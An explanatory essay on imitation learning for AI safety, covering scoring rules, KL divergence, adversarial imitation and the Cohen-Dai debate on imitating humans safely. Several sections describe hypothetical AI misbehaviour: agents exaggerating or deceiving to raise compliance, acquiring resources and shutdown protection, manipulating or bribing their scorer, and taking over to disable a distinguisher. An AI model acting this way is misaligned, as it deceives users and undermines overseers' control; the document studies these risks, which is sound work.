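# Training reinforcement learners to imitate humans

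## What it means to train a machine to answer as a human would

A human-imitator is a machine-learning system that answers a question the way a particular human would. Engineers judge it by how closely its answers resemble that person's, whereas they usually judge an automated system by its results, such as whether it won the game or found the fault. If the person would hesitate, guess or get the answer wrong, the imitator should do the same, and about as often.

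The idea appealed to researchers who study how to keep very capable AI systems under control. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the hope that a system copying a person could use its cognitive advantages and still "mostly stick to fairly normal strategies".

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an entry on a website that explains technical ideas, describes a set of questions, each of which a human can answer with a string of characters. A learner receives pairs of questions and answers. Given a question, it must then produce an answer similar to the one the human would give. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues state the same problem in symbols in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). A system A receives a question x in ordinary language and returns an answer y. It is trained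 on a large number of earlier pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), all from one person. They ask how to train A so that some statistical guarantee holds for its later answers. They also want a measurable score that goes up whenever the imitation gets better, and finding one is most of the difficulty.

In Arbital's version, the system should give answers *similar* to the human's, while Taylor and colleagues want it to end up giving *good* ones. They have in mind a trusted person with some time to think, so perhaps the two kinds of answer mostly coincide. But nothing in the training pairs ensures this, and a learner that copies the human faithfully will also copy the human's mistakes.

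The learner has to pick up enough of how the person answers to respond to questions outside the training examples. A table of stored questions and answers would reproduce every training answer but offer nothing on a new question.

### Policies, rewards and examples

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. For a system that answers questions, the situation is the question and the action is the answer, so the policy gives the probability q(y|x) that the system gives answer y when it receives question x. Similarly, p(y|x) is the probability that the human gives answer y to question x. This is a probability because the same person may answer the same question differently on different days. Imitation is perfect when q(y|x) equals p(y|x) for every question and every answer.

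There are two broad ways to train a policy. In *supervised learning*, each example comes with the desired answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make that answer more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, nobody has to supply the answer. The policy tries an action and receives a number called the *reward*, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded actions more frequent.

In chess, the rules determine the reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that text has no equivalent. They treat the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action, so the result of each action is fully known. For example, choosing "is" after "The color of the sky" produces "The color of the sky is". Only the reward is missing, and someone has to construct it from data. For an imitator, the data are the human's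 answers, so the reward has to measure how close the system's answers are to them.

### Turning resemblance into a number

Suppose someone asks Ruth what to do about a neighbour's dog that barks all night. She would suggest talking to the neighbour 70% of the time, leaving a note 28% of the time, and calling the police 2% of the time. A narrow imitation of Ruth nearly always recommends talking to the neighbour, while a wide one spreads its answers more evenly and recommends calling the police far more often than she would.

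| | Ruth, or a perfect imitator | Narrow imitator | Wide imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the neighbour | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Leave a note | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Call the police | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Expected log score | −0.684 | −1.389 | −0.960 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0 | 0.705 | 0.276 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0 | 0.283 | 0.577 |
| Chance of an exact match | 0.569 | 0.682 | 0.412 |

Even in this small example, the most obvious test of which system imitates Ruth better favours the wrong one. In that test, Ruth and the system answer separately, and the system earns a reward of 1 if the answers match. The narrow imitator matches Ruth 68 per cent of the time and a perfect imitator only 57 per cent, because a perfect imitator sometimes says "leave a note" on a day when Ruth says "talk". The best policy under this reward is to recommend a talk every time, which earns an average of 0.70, so the reward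 would train the system to drop every answer except Ruth's favourite.

The *log score* avoids this. The system assigns a probability to each possible answer, Ruth answers, and the score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to her answer. If Ruth says "leave a note", the narrow imitator scores log 0.01, or about −4.61 in natural logarithms, and the wide one scores log 0.20, or about −1.61. The perfect imitator averages −0.684 over Ruth's answers, and any other set of probabilities averages lower. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* when stating the true probabilities maximises the expected score.

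The shortfall from that best score has a name of its own, the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) of the imitator from the human:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y|x) · log [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ], where the sum runs over all answers y.

For the narrow imitator this comes to 1.389 − 0.684 = 0.705. The quantity is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q changes the result, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. KL(q‖p) averages over the imitator's answers instead of Ruth's, and in the example it is lower for the narrow imitator, even though KL(p‖q) is lower for the wide one.

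The reversal occurs because the two directions penalise different errors. KL(p‖q) is large when the system gives too little probability to an answer the human does give, as the narrow imitator does with notes, and it becomes infinite if the system gives zero probability to an answer the human sometimes gives. KL(q‖p) is large when the system gives answers the human hardly ever gives, as the wide imitator does when it sends for the police fifteen times as often as Ruth. Both directions are in use. Among the imitation algorithms that Sun and van der Schaar tabulate, FAIRL minimises KL(p‖q) and AIRL minimises KL(q‖p).

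Someone who fears bizarre answers more than monotonous ones would presumably prefer to control KL(q‖p), but it is harder to work with than KL(p‖q). Training to reduce KL(p‖q) requires only a supply of Ruth's answers and the system's own probabilities for them. Calculating KL(q‖p) directly requires the probability that Ruth would have given an answer the system made up, and no record of past answers contains that probability.

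### Why long answers make it harder

If a question has only three possible answers, one could ask Ruth many times and count how often she gives each. This doesn't work for letters, essays or computer programs, because there are too many possible replies. Suppose Ruth writes a hundred-word reply and has just two equally likely choices at each word. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ possible replies, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros, and the training data will usually contain only one of them. Even a perfect imitator would practically never reproduce it. The exact-match reward, already misleading for short answers, would therefore be zero on practically every attempt, leaving the learner with almost nothing to learn from.

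One solution is to reward answers that are equivalent to the human's, even if they are not identical. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which two programs count as equivalent if they pass the same tests, and two solutions to a mathematics problem if they reach the same final result. This makes success common enough to learn from, but ignores how the answer is reached. This drawback appeared when Damani and colleagues trained a language model on 22,000 examples of faulty Python programs with human repairs. When rewarded for passing the tests, the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, although its instructions told it not to. When trained by supervised learning to reproduce the human repairs, it made small, human-looking changes that often failed to fix the fault. Only the second model was imitating humans, and it had mainly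 learned what their repairs look like. Damani and colleagues suggest that this is because the demonstrations show directly how small a human's edit is, but only indirectly that the edit is correct.

Advice and stories have no test to pass, so the reward must come from another source. Arbital discusses two options, adversarial training and retrodiction. Adversarial training rewards the imitator for fooling a second system that tries to distinguish its answers from the human's. Retrodiction scores the imitator by the probability it assigned to the human's actual answer.

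The log score is convenient for long texts because it can be computed one word at a time. The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its first word, times the probability of its second word given the first, and so on, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. A system can therefore earn a meaningful score on a hundred-word reply without reproducing it. *A possible training procedure for human imitators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests doing this bit by bit. The system learns to predict the next bit of a string that a human wrote, then generates an answer by drawing bits one after another from its predictions.

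During training, the system always continues text that the human wrote, but when it produces an answer alone, it continues its own text. One odd word puts it in the middle of a sentence Ruth would never have started. The examples contain little that resembles such a sentence, so further odd words become more likely. Sun and van der Schaar give the standard result, due to Ross and colleagues. If a learner departs from the human's choice at a rate ε on the human's own sequences, the guaranteed limit on its total number of mistakes over T steps grows with T²ε. Leaving aside a constant added to the limit, a rate of one in a thousand over a hundred steps gives ten mistakes. If the learner can instead practise on sequences it produced itself, with a human available to show the right next step, the limit grows only with Tε, which gives a tenth of a mistake, again plus a constant. These are worst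 cases, and real systems may do much better. But the lower limit requires a human who is available throughout training, so it doesn't apply to a system trained only on a fixed set of old answers.

### Imitation in language models as of 2026

Imitation was an ordinary way to train machines well before chatbots. *How common is imitation?* (Paul Christiano, 2016) called it "a dominant training paradigm" that people in the field failed to notice because they used other names for it. Object recognition systems copied the people who labelled the pictures, and translation systems copied translators. Reinforcement learning was the main exception. Christiano saw a risk that imitation might stop working as systems grew, and that developers would then replace it or add something to it. He did not expect imitation itself to become dangerous.

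Training a large language model begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists web pages, books and articles as the usual material. *Supervised fine-tuning* commonly follows, with the same kind of prediction on a smaller set of worked examples, or demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar classify both stages as *behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which the algorithm raises the log-probability of whatever the demonstrator did.

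Neither pretraining nor fine-tuning quite produces the human-imitator that Taylor and colleagues describe. Pretraining text comes from a vast number of authors, so the model learns what *somebody* might write next, not what a particular trusted person would write. Fine-tuning draws on fewer demonstrators, but they need not be human. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), some developers start with reasoning written by another model, the "teacher".

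Reinforcement learning comes next, with rewards from one of two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. In the newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule compares the output with a reference answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, finds that the published recipes of two strong open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, both start with imitation to establish the form of an answer and then use reinforcement. DeepSeek-R1 went through this cycle twice, and the second round of imitation used the model's own best outputs from the first round of reinforcement.

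It is hard to say how much of the finished system is still imitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the best share of computing to use for reinforcement learning, but only for very small models. As the models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that share rose from about 20 to about 28 per cent. Small departures from the best share made little difference, but the upward trend was robust. It is not known whether the trend continues in models a thousand times larger.

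Reinforcement learning can also have imitation as its goal, the combination discussed on Arbital. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model reasons before it predicts the next piece of an ordinary text, and the reward depends on whether the prediction matches the text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) does something similar with longer segments. Supervised learning would struggle here because the texts contain what people wrote but not the thinking that led to it. With a reward, the system can learn to produce the human's words through reasoning that need not resemble the human's.

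## Why copying a human differs from pursuing a result

A furniture company will fail if its owner does nothing, and the owner asks how to make it profitable. Suppose there are three possible answers: renegotiate the lease, stop making sofas, or falsely advertise the sofas as fireproof. The company loses money on every sofa it sells, but the owner's grandfather designed them, so the owner would probably ignore advice to drop them. Ruth, who gave the advice about the barking dog in the earlier example, would never suggest lying to customers.

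| | Renegotiate the lease | Stop making sofas | Advertise them as fireproof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works if the owner does it | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Chance that the owner does it if told to | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Chance of profit after this answer | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Chance that Ruth gives this answer | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

An *outcome-directed agent*, which chooses actions for their expected effects on the world, recommends the false advertising, because that answer gives the best chance of profit. A system built to give the true answer recommends dropping the sofas, the measure most likely to work. An imitator of Ruth recommends the lease 60 per cent of the time and dropping the sofas the other 40 per cent. In symbols, the three targets are:

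- Best expected effect: y = argmax Σ P(o|x, y) · U(o), where the sum runs over outcomes o
- True answer: y = argmax P(y is correct | x)
- Ruth's answer: y drawn at random from q(y|x), where q(y|x) = p(y|x)

Here "argmax" means the answer y that makes the expression after it as large as possible, and U(o) is the value of the outcome o, in this case 1 for profit and 0 for failure.

Only the formula for the best effect contains P(o|x, y), the probability of what happens once the owner has read the answer. The agent's choice therefore depends on how stubborn the owner is and on any other effects its answer could have. If exaggerating the losses on sofas would raise the owner's compliance from 0.25 to 0.90, the agent would exaggerate, since 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 is more than 0.63. A truthful system has no such reason to exaggerate, but it would still have named the false advertising if that had been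 the measure most likely to work, because the owner only asked what would work.

The imitator's formula doesn't refer to outcomes or maximize anything. Ruth presumably thought about outcomes before she answered, so a copy of her answer reflects that thinking and her scruples.

### The copycat argument

Paul Christiano made the safety case for copying a human in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A "copycat" predicts what its user would do in its situation, then does it. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not scheme to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano liked how simple and robust this reasoning is. It requires no theory of what is good and no list of forbidden acts.

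Because Ruth is not a computer, Christiano interprets "in the system's situation" by imagining her operating the system by remote control, so that her outputs have the same format as its own. She may still have information that the system lacks. If only she has met the landlord, the system has to predict her answer from what it can observe, and its probabilities will average over what the landlord might have told her.

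Taylor and colleagues propose a similar objective, but start from a system that stops to consult a human whenever its training examples leave the right action unclear. They take this to its limit by making the human's advice the whole objective: "do what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think". They argue that if a system optimises this correctly, the outcome is no worse than if the trusted human had had the system's capabilities. How reassuring this is depends largely on whether the human deserves that trust.

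Copying a human removes the dangers that come from searching for the best result. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease. It might rent computers and search widely for remedies, which its operators would welcome, or it might fill the world with robotic laboratories that run fast experiments and damage the biosphere. An agent that compares plans only by how soon they yield a cure has no reason to reject the laboratories. It also has a reason to acquire money, computers and protection against being switched off, because these help with almost any task. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point. An imitator of a medical researcher would acquire resources only as far as the researcher would, probably by applying for a grant.

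Only a perfect copy of Ruth is guaranteed never to give an answer that she would never give. Suppose an imitator gives a total probability s to such answers. Only 1 − s remains for the answers she does give, so KL(p‖q), the measure of its distance from her, is at least −log(1 − s). Therefore s is at most 1 − e^(−KL), which is roughly the KL divergence itself when the divergence is small. An imitator with a divergence of 0.01 could give answers Ruth would never give up to about 1 per cent of the time, or about ten thousand times in a million questions. The divergence can be the same whether those answers are spelling mistakes or frauds.

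*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a more useful version for an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can hand decisions back to the human demonstrator. If an event would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time, the result puts an upper limit on its probability when the imitator runs instead. The imitator's requests for help quickly become rare. When the event is a catastrophe, the theorem is a formal version of the copycat argument, though it depends on the demonstrator remaining available.

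Christiano nevertheless thought the copycat was seriously flawed, mainly because a machine may be unable to do what its user does, in which case its closest copy can be a bad one.

### Faults that a faithful copy inherits

A perfect imitator of a fraudster commits fraud. If Ruth would recommend the fireproof advertisement nine times out of ten, her copy would recommend it just as often. It would also repeat her factual mistakes, even if its training data contained better information.

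Decent people in unusual positions pose a harder problem. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen, observed that humans are reasonably benign while they have little power over others, but that this changes quickly in unusual cases. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a bleaker comparison of humans to a badly designed AI that has passed certain tests on "a very narrow distribution of inputs". On this view, Ruth's good record as an adviser is much weaker evidence of what she would do with an army than of how she gives advice.

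This difference matters for Cohen's own proposal, in which the copies would do a job that the people they imitate had never done. The training data would come from people living in a house with a computer and responding at the keyboard to whatever appeared on the screen. Great numbers of copies, running faster than any person, would then stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Cohen was confident that seven billion copies would be enough, with one to monitor each person on Earth.

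Cohen replied to such worries that if the real humans don't try to take over the world when they step in to choose the next action, an accurate copy won't either. Cohen also thought that operators could keep the copies in check as they would any large workforce, through rewards, punishments and control of information. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI safety, answered that history offers no very robust way to do this, and that holding so much power might corrupt the real humans in charge. Dai's second point is stronger, because making the copies more accurate wouldn't help with it.

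### How imitation can turn back into planning

So far the imitator has produced Ruth's answers. An engineer might instead build an agent whose goal is to match Ruth's answers, but this brings back the dangers of pursuing a result. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that performs brain surgery on the trusted human to find out more precisely what that person would have done.

The log score rewards honest probabilities only if the forecaster cannot influence what it forecasts. Suppose Ruth is divided 60 to 40 between the lease and the sofas. Even a forecast that gives exactly those probabilities scores an average of 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4, or about −0.67. If she always said "renegotiate the lease", a perfect forecast would score 0, the maximum. An agent that can influence Ruth therefore gains by making her more predictable, whether by persuading her, tiring her out or limiting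 what she can say.

Whether a system would act on this depends on whether it plans for reward or was only shaped by it. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a system so that rewarded answers become more frequent, and the system may contain nothing that represents the reward. A planner has a model of the world that includes its future reward. It works out how each available action would change that reward and picks the best one. A planner might bribe its scorer at the first opportunity. A system only shaped by reward would more likely come to do so gradually, if answers that happened to influence the scorer earned more during training. It could learn to flatter the scorer this way without planning to.

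In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen first objected that an imitator scored by a distinguisher would have an incentive to take over the world and shut the distinguisher off, but then withdrew the objection for existing systems. In those, the distinguisher affects the imitator only through adjustments to its parameters, and the imitator has no belief that the distinguisher's verdict depends on the state of the world. Cohen allowed that the incentive might return in other designs. Training might also produce an *inner agent*, a goal-pursuing process inside the imitator, although *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects the arguments that this or other failures of imitation would threaten human extinction.

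A system's behaviour also depends on how far ahead it counts reward. Most reinforcement learning counts later rewards as well as the present one, usually at a discount. Suppose a system earns a reward for each answer that matches Ruth's and maximises the total over a year. It might give up some accuracy today to give advice that keeps Ruth busy, so that her later answers are short and easier to match. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) describes *myopic* reinforcement learning, which maximises only the present reward. A myopic system has no incentive to influence Ruth's later answers. The drawback is that a person has to judge the long-term value of each step, because the system optimises only the present reward.

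It also helps if the system cannot influence the human answer it is scored against. Training on old records guarantees this, since the system cannot change what Ruth wrote last year. For new questions, Dai described a procedure in which people answer a random sample without seeing the system's answers, and a simple program measures how close the two sets of answers are. The system then cannot gain by manipulating the people, provided the program has no security hole. This protects only the answers used for scoring. People read the system's other answers, which can affect them like any other advice.

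### Imitation and approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's preferences between answers, has a target that is easy to confuse with imitation. Let r(x, y) be the rating Ruth would give to answer y. An *approval-directed* system returns

y = argmax E[r(x, y)],

the answer with the highest expected rating. As Arbital defines the two, an imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take, and an approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of. Ruth might most approve of an answer that would never have occurred to her, such as licensing the sofa designs to a larger manufacturer. The approval-directed system can suggest this, while her imitator cannot. Leike and colleagues point out that someone who can't do a backflip could still teach one by rewarding the movements that lead up to it.

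But an approval-directed system again searches for an extreme, the answer Ruth would rate highest. One possible answer to the furniture question may be a business plan with invented sales figures, so convincing that she would rate it above every honest plan. She would never write it herself, so a good imitator would almost never produce it, but a sufficiently capable approval-directed system would find it and rank it first.

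For this reason, Christiano suggested in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that approval suits weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suits systems strong enough to copy a human. But a real system may be strong in some respects and weak in others. It could be persuasive enough to manipulate Ruth but not capable enough in other ways to imitate her, and then neither method is safe on its own.

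Seeking approval still differs from pursuing a result. If a user says "paint all the cars pink", an approval-directed system, as Arbital describes it, treats the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. In judging a step, the user considers whether it helps get the cars painted and, presumably, who owns them. An agent whose goal is pink cars needs every such consideration written into the goal beforehand.

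Christiano expected both imitation and approval to tolerate error fairly well. According to Arbital's *Act based agents*, a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that killing the user is not something the user would do or approve of. With a rough model, the system can also work out that it should ask the user what to do, which leads to a better model. However, Christiano could not say where this tolerance ends. A chess player can have preferences about a move, keeping a bishop, winning, and the reputation that winning brings. Somewhere along that range, a system that serves the player's preferences starts to pursue results, and Christiano admitted that the important change was hard to identify.

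### The human limit and ways past it

An imitator of Ruth gives advice about as good as Ruth's. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine-learning library, gives the example of a chess model that learns to copy Magnus Carlsen's games and can reach his level but not exceed it. Leike and colleagues mention a partial exception, in which systems outdo their demonstrators by performing the same actions faster and with fewer lapses. For an adviser, that could be valuable. A thousand copies of Ruth, available day and night, would make a very capable consultancy even if none of them ever had an idea that Ruth couldn't have had herself.

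The data are also expensive, because only a joiner can demonstrate how to make a chair, whereas almost anyone can say which of two chairs is more comfortable. Demonstrations also leave out much of the thinking. Leike and colleagues give the example of someone who solves a problem by noticing an analogy with a different field. The record contains the solution but perhaps no trace of the analogy, so it gives the learner little help in finding the next one. They concluded that imitation was unlikely to compete with other methods in the long run, though it might produce research assistants that could help make AI safe.

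Practice has largely matched that forecast. The AI researcher Jason Wei writes in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitation helps a model achieve its first successes, but developers generally avoid it after that because a model makes better use of its own strengths when it learns from its own attempts.

Christiano's way past the limit was to imitate a human who has AI assistance. To train a robot, a person might direct a system that already performs basic motions, and a second system would learn from that person how to string the motions together. One can repeat the step. In round k, Ruth answers with the help of the previous system, and the new system learns to imitate her assisted answers:

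qₖ(y|x) ≈ p(y | x, with help from qₖ₋₁).

Each system copies a human, but the human becomes more capable from round to round. Christiano thought users would not have to match their assistants exactly, as long as they could evaluate in a few days a decision that the AI makes in seconds.

Leike and colleagues describe a related method that copies the expert's reasoning step by step. An expert asked how many pineapples there are in Denmark might first ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long shops and households store them. A system trained on such examples can ask copies of itself these smaller questions and combine the answers. Developers can then run many copies at once, or train a new system to give the final answer without the intermediate steps. Leike and colleagues doubted that the method would always be economically competitive.

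The copycat argument still holds, but only in a weaker form. The final system never does anything that Ruth would not do with her assistants' help, yet nobody has decades of experience with how she acts with that help. If an assistant misleads her in the second round, the next system learns the answer she gave as a result and gives it back to her as help in the following round.

### Whether a faithful imitator is harder to build than a capable agent

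In 2016, Taylor and colleagues raised the possibility that accurate imitation could take much longer to develop than a capable outcome-directed agent. The safety of imitation may then come too late to matter. To imitate an engineer designing a new kind of jet engine, a system might have to learn a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder than learning engineering.

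Under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen and Dai disagreed about how hard it is to imitate humans safely. Dai held that "human imitations that are accurate enough to be safe" are a much smaller target than human-level AI in general, and need more specific and more expensive data. Cohen answered that the two tasks are about equally difficult. An agent that acts in the world has to model the world, including the people in it, while an imitator has to model a few people, including what they believe about the world. The agent also needs computing time for planning, which the imitator largely avoids.

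Dai then said that developers would probably create a capable agent by using a crude learning method and enormous computing power to produce a much better learner. That learner would need relatively little data to learn what it needed to know about humans. To create an imitator, developers would need the crude method to learn human behavior directly. Cohen thought the comparison was unfair because the crude method could equally well produce a better general predictor, which developers could then train on human actions.

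Dai and Cohen disagreed about how much more detail an imitator has to learn about people than an agent pursuing a result does. An agent can model people as roughly or as finely as its task requires. Dai argued that an imitator has to reproduce even quirks and biases that make no difference to safety or usefulness, because nobody knows which parts of a mind are safe to leave out. Cohen conceded that learning from reward needs less data than imitating a person for chess and, to a lesser extent, for driving, but did not think this held for an agent trying to take over the world. Such an agent would have to model how people reason strategically and how to deceive them, which is also the difficult part of imitation. "Maybe this is our crux," Cohen wrote. Dai granted the point for the sake of argument, but suspected that an AI could kill everyone without understanding people so well.

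Cohen also argued that an imitator would take less time to train than a dangerous agent. If an imitator needs h steps to learn to predict humans, a dangerous agent needs those h steps plus d more to learn how to take over, so a careful team with more computers than its rivals should finish first. Dai replied that the rivals could sooner build a profitable agent for jobs that require little understanding of people, and spend the profits on more computers. Cohen called this a good point.

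By 2026, language models had provided evidence for part of each side's argument. Training them to predict human writing had proved a very good way to produce general ability. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that pretrained models have broad capabilities, but that higher accuracy on particular tasks generally depends on later training. A reader of Steve Byrnes's post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* highlighted that imitation teaches a model something with every token, or piece of text, while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach it anything new. This helps explain why developers start with imitation. All this favours Cohen's claim that a general predictor is no harder to build than a general agent.

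Dai was right that a reward can spare a learner much irrelevant detail, at least in the later stages. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that fine-tuning with a learned reward can need less data than fine-tuning on fixed examples, because the learner has to search only part of the space of possible policies. More importantly, developers built capable agents before anyone had built an accurate imitator of a trusted person, by taking a rough imitator of millions of writers and training it further for results. Dai had worried that people would deploy capable systems before they could model humans accurately enough for safety, and seems to have been right about the order of events.

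Dai's stricter claim is that imitating a human accurately enough to be safe is even harder, and it remains largely untested. Accurate next-word prediction on web pages is weak evidence of how closely a system would imitate a particular person making a rare and dangerous decision. That person may never have faced such a decision, in which case there would be no record of it.

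## Rewarding the imitator for fooling a distinguisher

In adversarial training, a second system, the *distinguisher* (called the discriminator in machine-learning papers), estimates the probability that the human wrote a given answer. The imitator earns a reward when the distinguisher classifies its answer as the human's. The distinguisher learns from examples how the imitator's answers differ from the human's, so nobody has to define resemblance in advance.

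Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced this game as a way to generate pictures, and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and the police. Applied to Ruth, one round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a batch of questions that Ruth has answered and looks up her answers.
2. The imitator answers the same questions.
3. The distinguisher assigns each answer y to question x a number D(x, y), its estimate of the probability that Ruth wrote it.
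4. The program adjusts the distinguisher so that D rises on Ruth's answers and falls on the imitator's.
5. The imitator answers another batch, and the program adjusts it so that answers with a high D become more frequent.

One could instead fully train the distinguisher before each update to the imitator. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this because it takes too much computation and makes the distinguisher overfit when examples are limited. In their experiments, they alternated between updating the distinguisher once and updating the imitator once.

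### The best possible distinguisher

Both systems act on the same quantity. Training adjusts D to raise it and q to lower it:

min over q, max over D: E[log D(x, y)] for y from p + E[log(1 − D(x, y))] for y from q

This is the log score again, now applied to guesses about who wrote an answer. The log score is highest for true probabilities, so the best distinguisher gives the actual chance that the answer is Ruth's. If half the answers come from her and half from the imitator, that chance is

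D*(x, y) = p(y|x) / [p(y|x) + q(y|x)].

For the two imperfect imitators of Ruth's advice about the barking dog, it works out like this:

| | Ruth | Narrow imitator | D* against the narrow one | Wide imitator | D* against the wide one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the neighbour | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Leave a note | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Call the police | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

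The narrow imitator hardly ever recommends a note, so an answer that recommends one almost certainly came from Ruth. This imitator therefore gains by recommending notes more often. The wide imitator loses most when it recommends the police. Against a perfect imitator, D* is 0.5 for every answer, so the distinguisher can do no better than guess at random.

Putting D* into the objective leaves the imitator with −log 4 + 2·JS(p, q) to minimise. JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence:

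JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero only when p and q agree, and it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, whereas the KL divergence can be infinite. The narrow imitator scores 0.090 and the wide one 0.085, so the measure barely separates them. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the imitator's distribution converges to the human's if the distinguisher is optimal at every step and the imitator's probabilities change in small enough steps. The proof assumes that training adjusts these probabilities directly, but in practice training adjusts a network's parameters, so the guarantee no longer holds.

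### Why text calls for reinforcement learning

With pictures, the program can calculate how D would change if one pixel were slightly lighter, and trace that back to the imitator's parameters. It can't do this with words, because "lease" can't be changed slightly towards "sofas", so there is no small change whose effect on D it could calculate.

The usual solution is to use D as the reward. The imitator writes several answers to the same question, the distinguisher scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. Each answer contributes (R − average R) · ∇ log q(y|x) to the update, where R is its reward and ∇ log q(y|x) is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more probable. This doesn't require differentiating through the words. But the signal is crude, because the imitator gets one number for a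 whole letter, with no indication of which sentence exposed it.

R can be computed from D in more than one way. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), which uses a language model to invent new formulas for doing this, starts from the fact that log[D/(1 − D)] approximates log(p/q). Averaged over the imitator's own answers, this log ratio equals −KL(q‖p). This direction of the KL divergence penalises answers the human would hardly ever give. No record of Ruth's past answers was enough to calculate it, but a good distinguisher provides an estimate from samples alone.

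The choice of reward matters to anyone who wants an imitator for safety. Suppose the distinguisher recognises an answer Ruth would never give. With the log ratio as reward, the penalty for that answer is unlimited. With plain D as reward, the answer earns 0, while a perfect imitator's answers earn 0.5, so if such answers are rare, they barely lower the imitator's average reward. Developers still often prefer bounded rewards, because unlimited ones make training erratic.

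### The Sudoku test

Arbital illustrates the attraction of the game with Sudoku. Suppose humans always solve the puzzle and the imitator solves it 20 per cent of the time. The distinguisher can then label every correct grid "human" and every faulty one "imitator". This only requires checking grids, which is far easier than filling them in. Given an even mix of human and imitator grids, the distinguisher correctly labels all of the human grids and 80 per cent of the imitator's, or 90 per cent overall.

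The distinguisher's accuracy of 90 per cent is informative because a perfect imitator is known to bring it down to 50 per cent. If the imitator improves until it solves 60 per cent of the puzzles, the accuracy drops to 70 per cent. The log score has no such known target. The score of a perfect imitator of Ruth's advice about the dog, −0.684, was known only because the probabilities were made up for the example. With a real person, nobody knows how much of a poor score is due to the imitator and how much to the person's own unpredictability. Arbital therefore counts it as an advantage of adversarial training that one can tell when the imitation is bad.

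Arbital's other advantage is that whenever an efficient way to imitate the human exists, an imitator can earn a good score by using it. The game asks only for answers, so any method of producing them will do. This matters for systems that reason before they answer. To apply the log score to such a system, one has to add up the probability of the human's answer over every line of reasoning that could have led to it:

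q(y|x) = Σ q(y, z|x), where the sum runs over all possible reasoning texts z.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out that there are far too many such texts to compute the sum. A distinguisher can judge the finished answer without that sum.

Training may not find a good score even when one is available, and the promise of a good score no longer holds if the imitator can't do what the human does. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post by Christiano, describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the learner can't learn to. The distinguisher may come to use the star as the sign of a human. The learner could then chase stars it never gets and finish with very few points, even though it was capable of scoring as highly as the human. Christiano proposes letting the human help the learner fool the distinguisher.

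### Inverse reinforcement learning as imitation

The game has an ancestor in robotics. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that the behaviour would maximise. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to tasks such as driving, where people find it hard to write down how to trade off one aim against another. They assumed that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of known features:

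R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s).

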